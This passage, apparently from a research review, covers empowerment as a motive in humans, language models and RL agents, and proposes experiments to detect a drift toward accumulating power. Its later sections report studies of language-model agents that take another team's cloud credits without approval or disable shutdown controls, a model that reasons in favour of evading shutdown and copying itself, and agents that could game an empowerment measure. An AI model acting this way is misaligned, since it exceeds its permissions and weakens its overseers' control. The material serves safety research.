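*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) offers better evidence about motives because it analyses individual choices. It covers 29,493 people who made about 4.7 million attempts to combine elements in the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to discover up to 720. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The game gave these players no external reward for discoveries.

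Here, an element's empowerment was the number of different elements it could produce when combined with any other element in the game. "Human" can produce 83 and "alien" only one. This measure counts options, not bits of information, and it includes combinations with elements the player may not have discovered yet.

Since players do not know the recipes in advance, Brändle and colleagues used two neural networks to approximate their guesses. The networks learned from word meanings and part of the recipe list. The value of combining A and B was

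V(A, B) = P(success) × Σᵢ P(result is i) × E(i)

where E(i) is the empowerment of element i. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a combination works half the time, and that a success produces a human in four cases out of five and an alien in the fifth. Its value is 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1), or 33.3.

The main competing explanation was that players preferred elements they had rarely used. Brändle and colleagues paired each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have made, and tested which explanation better predicted the choice. A model that included both fitted best, with a coefficient of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for rare use. Players were also more likely to keep playing after discovering elements with many uses.

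However, people who only wanted their combinations to work would also appear to seek empowerment, because a failed combination produces nothing. To separate the two motives, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failed choices only with other failed ones. Empowerment still predicted the choices, but its coefficient was only 0.08. That test used the game's true recipes instead of the networks' guesses, so this coefficient is not strictly comparable with the original one, but much of the original effect may reflect a wish to succeed.

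Players also needed to understand what the elements were. In a follow-up experiment that rewarded players for new elements, 97 people played a smaller version with ordinary names and pictures, while 98 played a version with the same recipes but nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the first group and −0.05 in the second. This fits the earlier argument that an agent has little reason to gather a material before it knows a use for it.

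The game provides no evidence about accumulation, because elements are never used up and a player has no use for a second copy. It supports the narrower claim that people prefer to acquire versatile things.

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, 2025) separated control from variety more cleanly. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that produced stars. One always made stars of the same size, another made a size that matched the slot the person used, and the third made random sizes. With three slots, only the machine that matched sizes to slots gives its user any empowerment (log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits).

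When Yiu and colleagues asked people which machine they would keep for making new things, 75 per cent of adults and 49 per cent of children chose that one. They had a practical reason, since they might need several sizes. For play, 59 per cent of adults still chose it, but the children's choices were spread about evenly. The adults' answers suggest that they valued control even without a task. The question did not test whether they would have wanted a second machine.

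### Language models in the same game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compares language models with Brändle and colleagues' human players in Little Alchemy 2. In 500 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 35 elements on average and people found 42. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, found 177.

Empowerment had almost no influence on the choices of most models, but it influenced o1's choices more than people's. Nobody had rewarded o1 for empowerment in this game. It may have been better at predicting which elements would be useful, or it may have learned some of the recipes from its training text. Pan and colleagues also raised an element's empowerment value after a successful combination and lowered it after a failure. A model that simply reused elements that had worked before would therefore have appeared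 to be more influenced by empowerment.

### Estimating empowerment from text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents EELMA, a method that estimates empowerment from records of what an agent read and did. EELMA is meant to be a general measure of ability that does not require researchers to design a goal for every test.

EELMA estimates a form of effective empowerment based on single actions instead of skills. It measures how much the agent's next action reveals about a randomly chosen later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) calls this version "action empowerment".

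Text makes this hard to measure by counting, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state. EELMA therefore uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together. It then learns to score how well a later observation o₊ fits the current observation o, both with and without knowledge of the action a. The estimate is the average difference:

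Ê = average of [score(o, a, o₊) − score(o, o₊)]

For example, suppose that knowing the current web page makes a certain later page four times as likely as usual, and that also knowing which link the agent clicked makes it 16 times as likely as usual. The click then accounts for a factor of four, or 2 bits.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. They could also calculate empowerment directly in these games. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94, so EELMA put states in nearly the right order. The researchers could not do this check on websites, where the true values are unknown.

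They then tested whether agents with higher empowerment performed better in two more realistic settings. They compared four models on WebArena, which contains working copies of websites, and three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, on τ-bench, where agents use software tools to handle customer requests. They measured performance by average reward, which gave less credit for slower successes.

| Setting | Relationship between empowerment and performance |
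|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | Rose together, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | No clear relationship |
| τ-bench: airline | Rose together |
| τ-bench: retail | Smaller models had higher empowerment but performed worse |

Across all 16 combinations of model and website in WebArena, the correlation was only 0.39, but the best of five simpler measures, the variety of states visited, reached just 0.16.

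In the exceptions, EELMA counted outcomes as control even when they didn't help the agent with its task. In the retail test, the models succeeded at only 3 to 7 per cent of tasks. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, and EELMA counted the many different error messages as distinct outcomes. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen left the test site, a copy of Reddit, in about 40 per cent of its attempts, mostly for the real site. This raised its estimated empowerment while it failed at its tasks. Song and colleagues' records suggest that the model often confused the copy with the real site, though an observer might think it was trying to gain wider access.

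Empowerment can also change even when an agent's goal stays the same. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, the agents became worse at pursuing their task, and their estimated empowerment in the grid world fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

### Which actions EELMA flagged

Song and colleagues required agents to log in before using a shop's administration pages, and they call this a case study of power-seeking. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. Without memory, it never logged in, though it had only 20 attempts. GPT-4o-mini never logged in either.

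EELMA gave high scores to the actions that opened up the site. Typing a valid username or password scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.094. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects errors in the estimate. The difference between valid and invalid entries was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames, of which only 22 were invalid.

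The method had therefore identified an important action without anyone labelling logins in advance. That could help people monitor agents, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o wanted more access. Its tasks required it to log in, and its instructions gave the location of the passwords. Song and colleagues caution that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, and that the measure misses some forms of power, such as influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions.

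EELMA could also miss an agent that seeks power consistently, because predictable actions carry no information. In an exact calculation, an agent that always logged in as an administrator would score zero at the login page. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by giving agents many different goals, so that they behaved differently in similar situations.

### Training on someone else's control

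As of early December 2026, no known published work trains a language-model agent to maximise its own empowerment. The closest is *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), in which a model learns to complete predictable code so that its user can concentrate on design decisions. Its reward is based on the user's control, not the model's. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) organises intrinsic rewards for language models by the kind of novelty they measure. It also describes a method whose only reward is the model's certainty in its own answers.

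Song and colleagues suggest using EELMA's estimates to train agents, but warn that this could encourage agents to game the measure or explore unsafely. The retail test shows that an agent could game the measure by inventing commands that produce different error messages, which would raise its estimated empowerment without giving it access to anything.

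## What experiment would show a drift toward accumulating power?

An empowerment-driven agent that gathers wood may be doing exactly what its reward encourages. To show a drift, researchers would have to predict how much such an agent should collect and then find that it collects more. Nobody has published such a test, so the programme described here is a proposal. It builds on SEE, the algorithm that Ji and colleagues ran in Crafter, and borrows some parts from studies of other questions.

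An agent could drift toward accumulating power in two ways. It could hoard things that its objective gives it no reason to hold, because of a bad habit or a faulty estimate. Or it could be in an environment where having control makes it easier to gain more, so that it never has a reason to stop even if it follows its objective perfectly. Better training should reduce the first kind of drift but speed up the second, so the tests have to distinguish them.

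### What to measure

The main measure is surplus. If an agent holds m units of an item and could use at most u of them within its horizon, then

surplus = max(0, m − u)

Researchers could estimate u by training a separate policy to use up the item as fast as possible. With a discount factor, they could stop once 95 per cent of outcomes have occurred, which takes about 60 steps for a factor of 0.95 and 3,000 for 0.999.

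Upkeep, likely losses and trade all count as uses of a resource. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents that faced a hunger penalty carried an excess of the goods they produced most efficiently. They traded these for the goods they consumed, so an observer who ignored the trading would have mistaken the excess for hoarding.

The experiment should measure variety separately, because the objective favours a mixed stock. It could use the effective number of kinds, which is 2 raised to the entropy, in bits, of the materials' shares of the stock. This number is 1 for twelve stones and 4 for three units each of four materials.

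To test whether agents gather resources before they need them, researchers could show some agents that they are about to leave a forest for a desert, and compare their loads with those of agents that will stay. The empowerment objective predicts that the departing agents will carry more. Equally large loads in both groups would suggest a fixed habit.

With rivals present, the area an agent controls is the number of resource cells that it alone harvests over, say, 1,000 steps. Access denied is the drop in the rivals' harvest minus the amount the agent harvested itself. Suppose the rivals collect 100 logs in a copy of the world without the agent and 60 when it is there. If the agent took 25 logs, it denied them the other 15.

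The agent's own harvest has to be subtracted from the total because crowding alone reduces everyone's share. In *Multi-Agent Craftax*, Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) found that resource collection fell steadily as they added agents, although no agent was rewarded for keeping others out. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) tracks efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace across the whole group. Individual rewards alone would not have shown that some agents became more skilled and then earned less, because they had used up the shared resource.

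Researchers should take all these measurements while the seeking policy is in control, because the skills are meant to use what it gathers. Ji and colleagues already plot achievements from the first 100 steps separately from later ones. The proposed test would keep the seeking policy in control for the whole episode and record the amount of every item at every step. SEE always hands over to a skill after 100 steps, so the policy has never learned what to do after that. Training would have to vary the handover time, for example between 100 and 10,000 steps.

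### How much should an obedient agent collect?

SEE has two discount factors, which Ji and colleagues set to the same value. One determines how far ahead outcomes count. The other determines how much future empowerment counts in the seeking policy. For either factor, values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 give horizons of about 20, 100 and 1,000 steps.

An invented example shows why researchers should vary the two separately. An agent starts in a depot full of identical stones. It can load any number of them, but the door locks behind it when it leaves. Loading a stone lowers the agent's empowerment by 2 bits in total, because it spends two steps in a cramped corner. Outside, it can use up one stone per step, and the outcome is the number it has used after n steps, where n is fixed to give the example a sharp limit.

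As in the earlier example of spending blocks, the mth stone adds log₂((m + 1)/m) bits at every later step until m exceeds n. If the agent's patience is H steps, and ignoring the delay while it loads, the stone is worth taking when

H × log₂((m + 1)/m) ≥ 2 and m ≤ n

These are the stocks that an agent following its objective should take.

| Outcomes counted over | Patience of 20 steps | Patience of 100 steps | Patience of 1,000 steps |
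|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 13 stones | 20 stones | 20 stones |
| 100 steps | 13 stones | 71 stones | 100 stones |
| 1,000 steps | 13 stones | 71 stones | 720 stones |

The size of an agent's stockpile is not evidence of a drift toward accumulating power unless the observer knows how patient the agent is and over how many steps outcomes count. A patient agent that leaves with 720 stones is following its objective if outcomes count over 1,000 steps, but hoarding if they count over 20.

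The most useful condition combines a short outcome window with long patience. Agents in this condition have plenty of time to benefit from a stock, but they gain nothing from having more than 20 stones. If they leave with about 20, the result counts against hoarding. If they take 300, or if their stock grows as their patience increases from 100 to 1,000 steps, they are collecting more than their objective rewards. If agents take 300 in all nine conditions, that would suggest they have learned to fill their packs regardless of the condition.

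A longer horizon doesn't always justify a larger stock, because it also gives an agent time to restock. If the depot stays open, so that the agent can fetch another stone in two steps and spend it in a third, the largest stock in the table falls from 720 to about 220. Longer horizons can also even out empowerment between places. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) found that at 32 steps it was almost uniform across a small grid world. Researchers should run the experiment with the depot open and with it closed, since an agent that responds to the objective should take less when it can restock.

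SEE would need changes for the longest horizon, a discount factor of 0.999. In Crafter, its classifier learned from side runs of up to 900 steps, but about 41 per cent of outcomes at that discount factor would lie more than 900 steps ahead. The discount factor can also change how well an agent learns. Of the ten discount factors compared in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 0.938 performed best when rewards were concentrated and 0.969 when they were more spread out. A small stock at 0.999 might therefore mean only that the agent had learned badly, so the agent's competence needs to be checked separately in each condition.

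### Changing what counts as an outcome

The published Crafter agents controlled their inventory because their reward covered only that. The proposed test is to train new agents in the same world with three sets of outcome variables: the inventory, the agent's position, and everything the agent observes.

If the reward measures only control over position, an agent still has a reason to carry a pickaxe, which lets it tunnel, and stones, which it can lay across water. It has no direct reason to carry diamonds. If agents stop gathering under this reward, the gathering in Crafter probably came from the way the designers defined control. If agents collect mainly what helps them move or survive, they are acquiring resources as a means to control, which would be the best evidence yet for the original prediction but wouldn't show a drift. If they keep accumulating diamonds, that would be evidence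 of hoarding.

Rewarding control over everything the agent observes is a weaker test, because the agent might find so much to control in the scenery that it neglects its inventory. If agents still gathered resources under this reward, that would be informative, but a failure to gather would be only weak evidence that they lack interest in resources.

Researchers could test this more directly with useless tokens. The idea comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gave language-model agents permission to take a shortcut and compared cases in which the shortcut helped with cases in which it did not. In Craftax, researchers could scatter two kinds of token that are equally common and equally easy to collect, one that opens doors and one that does nothing. If neither token's count is an outcome variable, an agent that follows its objective should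 learn to collect only the useful tokens.

The test is more informative if the number of useless tokens the agent holds counts as an outcome. Suppose ten tokens lie within reach and the agent can pick them up but never put them down. Before it takes any, it can finish with any number from zero to ten, which gives it 3.46 bits of control. Once it has taken all ten, that control is gone. An empowerment maximiser should therefore stay nearby and leave the tokens on the ground, whereas an agent that values possessions should take them all.

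### Storage, upkeep and time

Raising the storage limit would show whether an agent stops collecting by choice or because it has run out of room. Researchers could allow 99, 999 and then unlimited stones while keeping both horizons fixed. Once the limit is above the predicted stock, raising it further should not change how many stones the agent holds. A stock that rises with every new limit would be strong evidence of hoarding.

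The agent should carry fewer stones if they slow it down. Suppose each stone slows the agent enough to make it lose 0.05 bits per step. In the condition that justified 720 stones, the predicted stock then falls to 27, because the loss continues for as long as the agent carries the stone. An agent that still leaves with hundreds is no longer responding to what its stock is worth. Upkeep that consumes stones, such as a toll on every bridge, should instead raise the predicted stock.

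A slow drift has time to appear if the environment doesn't reset. Full Craftax allows episodes of 100,000 steps, ten times the limit in Crafter. An obedient agent should build up its stock to a steady level and then replace only what it loses. If its surplus is still growing after 50,000 steps in a world that offers no new uses for it, the agent is accumulating.

All these changes test for hoarding. To test whether control can compound, researchers could let the agent build helpers. Suppose each helper takes 20 stones to build, follows a separate order at every step and can switch its own lamp on or off. Each one adds a full bit, however many the agent already has. At 2 bits per stone, building a helper gives up 40 bits. It returns 20 bits over the future of an agent with a patience of 20 steps, or 100 bits with a patience of 100. An impatient agent should therefore build none, while a patient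 one should keep building until it runs out of stone or space. If the patient agent did keep building, that would be a real drift toward power, produced by the objective working as intended.

### Rivals for a scarce resource

The experiment should at first keep the rivals' behaviour fixed, so that a change in the agent's behaviour cannot come from rivals that are also learning. It could follow *Melting Pot 2.0*, which places newly trained agents among unfamiliar players. Some of these players harvest sustainably but attack other players, and some are peaceful but take too much.

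In the proposed test, wood is scarce and grows back slowly. Some rivals collect it, and others walk around without taking anything. An agent that follows its objective might collect wood early and block the collectors, but it should mostly ignore the wanderers. When wood becomes plentiful, the agent should stop defending the forest.

An agent that defends one patch against competitors would therefore support the prediction that empowerment can make agents territorial, but not the claim that they drift toward power. The evidence for a drift would be stronger if the agent kept expanding the area it defends after its stock had levelled off, or kept excluding rivals when wood was plentiful and the rivals were harmless.

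### Comparison agents of equal ability

The experiment should compare empowerment-driven agents with agents driven by novelty, by entropy (variety in what they do or experience) and by survival alone. If those agents hoard just as much, empowerment is not the explanation. To test the measures, the experiment should also include an agent that earns a point at every step for each item it holds. If the surplus measure cannot identify that agent as a hoarder, it cannot be relied on to identify others.

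These agents have to be equally skilled, because one that never learned to make a pickaxe will own little regardless of its motive. Researchers could first train an agent on the game's own rewards until it makes a stone pickaxe in, say, 90 per cent of new worlds. They would then make copies, give each copy one of the motives and continue training. All the copies would start with the same knowledge and habit of gathering, so later differences would come mainly from the new reward. At the end, researchers would briefly restore the game's rewards to check that every copy could still craft.

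This procedure would also show how long the old habit lasts. If the survival agent still collects iron after a billion steps, the empowerment agent's continued collecting is weak evidence of a motive.

### Errors that can imitate a result

An agent can stop accumulating resources because its empowerment estimate has reached its upper limit. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes that the InfoNCE estimate, which SEE's classifier uses, cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch. SEE's cap is 10 bits, and choosing how many of 720 stones to spend would account for 9.5 of them, so the agent would get almost no extra reward for adding a second material.

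Comparing 65,536 skills instead of 1,024 would raise the ceiling to 16 bits. However, *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a reliable lower bound calculated from N samples cannot be much larger than ln N, so each further bit requires roughly twice as much data. Counting only a few outcome variables would be better because it would keep the true values well below the ceiling.

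The way a game reports the inventory can also create a false plateau. Full Craftax shows the agent n units of an item as √n/10. The first stone changes that number by 0.1, but the 99th by only 0.005, which a classifier could easily miss. Treating each count as a separate category would avoid this.

Other errors could make an agent gather surplus resources even if it isn't drifting toward accumulating power. For example, the seeking policy could still be gathering because it learned to do so early in SEE's training. Researchers could check by training a new seeking policy from scratch with the finished skills. If the new policy gathers less, the original surplus was probably left over from early training.

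Researchers could also test the empowerment estimate itself. Craftax, built by Matthews and colleagues, lets a program access the entire state of the world as a single object, so they could copy a state, add stones to the agent's pack and see how the estimate changes. If the estimate keeps rising after the agent has more stones than it could spend, a hoarding agent is following a faulty estimate. If the estimate levels off where it should but the agent keeps collecting, the policy is at fault. In small worlds like the depot, researchers could compare the whole curve of estimates with the exact values.

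The five training runs behind SEE's Crafter result are too few to rule out that training occasionally produces an agent that hoards resources. If 30 per cent of runs produced such an agent, there would be a 17 per cent chance of seeing none in five runs and about a 3 per cent chance of seeing none in ten. Testing each trained agent in many worlds does not solve this, because all of its episodes come from the same training run.

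Running each of the nine horizon conditions ten times would take 90 training runs. If each run used 3.8 billion simulated steps, as SEE did in Crafter, they would take about 15 days in total on a single graphics card at the best speed Matthews and colleagues measured for Craftax. SEE's extra networks would make the runs slower, but a university laboratory could still easily run the experiment.

Researchers should preregister the study by publishing their predictions and analysis plan before they start. Five measures under eight kinds of change give 40 comparisons, and about two would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if there were no real effects. Researchers should therefore choose one main result in advance, such as the surplus held by patient agents with a short outcome window, and set the threshold for calling it hoarding. They should also specify when in training to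 measure the agents and how to treat those that never learn to gather.

### Where could researchers run the tests?

Full Craftax is the best starting point for testing agents on their own. It allows much larger stocks than Craftax-Classic, and its ground level is essentially the Craftax-Classic world, where SEE already works. The lower floors would add new recipes and dangers, but they may be too hard. In late 2025, Al Omari and colleagues reported that the best agent scored 18 per cent of the maximum reward. Starting on the ground level would make it easier to tell whether an agent had stopped gathering or had never learned how.

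BuilderBench, the simulator in which Ji and colleagues trained a gripper to approach three cubes, would suit tests of the outcome variables. It has one robot arm and an adjustable number of cubes, and the designer chooses what the agent observes (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025). It has no inventory, but researchers could scatter dozens of cubes and count how many the arm pulls close. The arm would have a surplus if it gathered more cubes than it could move within its horizon.

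Tests with rivals could use Craftax-MA, the basic version of Multi-Agent Craftax. It supports any number of agents and lets each have its own reward. Al Omari and colleagues trained four agents for 250 million steps in 57 minutes. They describe trading and damage between players only for a second version, Craftax-Coop, which gives three agents fixed roles that force them to cooperate.

Larger contests could use the world in *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023), which has combat, 128 agents, seven resources and 16 types of item. Researchers can query the complete game state and a log of events, which would make area and access easy to measure. They would have to close the market, since trade gives an agent a use for almost any surplus. They would also have to remove the assigned tasks, which in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement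 Learning* (2025) include acquiring items and defeating other agents. Competence could be a problem here too, since Suárez and colleagues report that even the top entries in an earlier competition did not learn to use all of the game's systems.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes a game that offers a smaller test of exclusion. The game, Commons Harvest: Closed, puts apples in rooms that a single player can defend. The apples stop growing back if players exhaust a patch, so an agent that keeps others out may be protecting its food supply. A second version in which apples always grow back would remove that reason for keeping others out.

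| Environment | Tests it could host | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full Craftax | Horizon, storage, upkeep, tokens and long episodes | Rivals; room for more than 99 of an item |
| BuilderBench | Changes to the outcome variables | Inventory, survival needs and rivals |
| Craftax-MA | Competition for scarce materials | Trading and damage between players |
| Neural MMO 2.0 | Territory and exclusion among many agents | Building; an easy way to rule out useful surpluses |
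| Commons Harvest: Closed | Defence of a single room | Recipes and a stock to build up |

None of these environments includes useless tokens, penalties for carrying items or helpers that take orders, so researchers would have to add them. The locked depot needs only a small new world. It should come first because its exact predictions would reveal a faulty estimator before researchers started larger runs.

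### Systems trained for other goals

Even a clear result would apply only to agents whose reward is control. For a system that writes software or handles customer accounts, control is useful only as a means, and the amount it has reason to acquire depends on its task. An empowerment agent that stops at 20 stones does so because another stone would not increase its reward, but a system with an open-ended task might still have a use for more.

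*Instrumental Choices* tested ten language models on seven simulated office tasks, each with a shortcut such as taking another team's cloud credits without approval or disabling shutdown controls. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, and two models accounted for two-thirds of those cases. When the shortcut was the only way to finish the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. This suggests the models took resources mainly when a task required them. The tasks ended once the work was done, so they could not show whether a model would have kept acquiring more.

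The tendency can also change during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave successive versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think 76 test prompts about behaviour such as evading shutdown and copying itself. Before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, 25 per cent of the answers contained reasoning in favour of such behaviour. The share rose to 46.1 per cent early in that training and had fallen to 11.8 per cent by the end. These figures are approximate, since two AI judges agreed on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak. They also describe what the model wrote, not what it would have done. Still, the same kind of training coincided with both a rise and a fall, so a trend in Craftax would be a poor guide to the trend in a language model.

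Schneider and colleagues trained agents to maximise empowerment in a grid world and then switched them to an ordinary task. Repeating this in Craftax would show whether agents that learned to stockpile resources under the empowerment reward keep doing so after it is removed. It would not show how often training on ordinary tasks, with no reward for control at any stage, produces a system that seeks control for its own sake.
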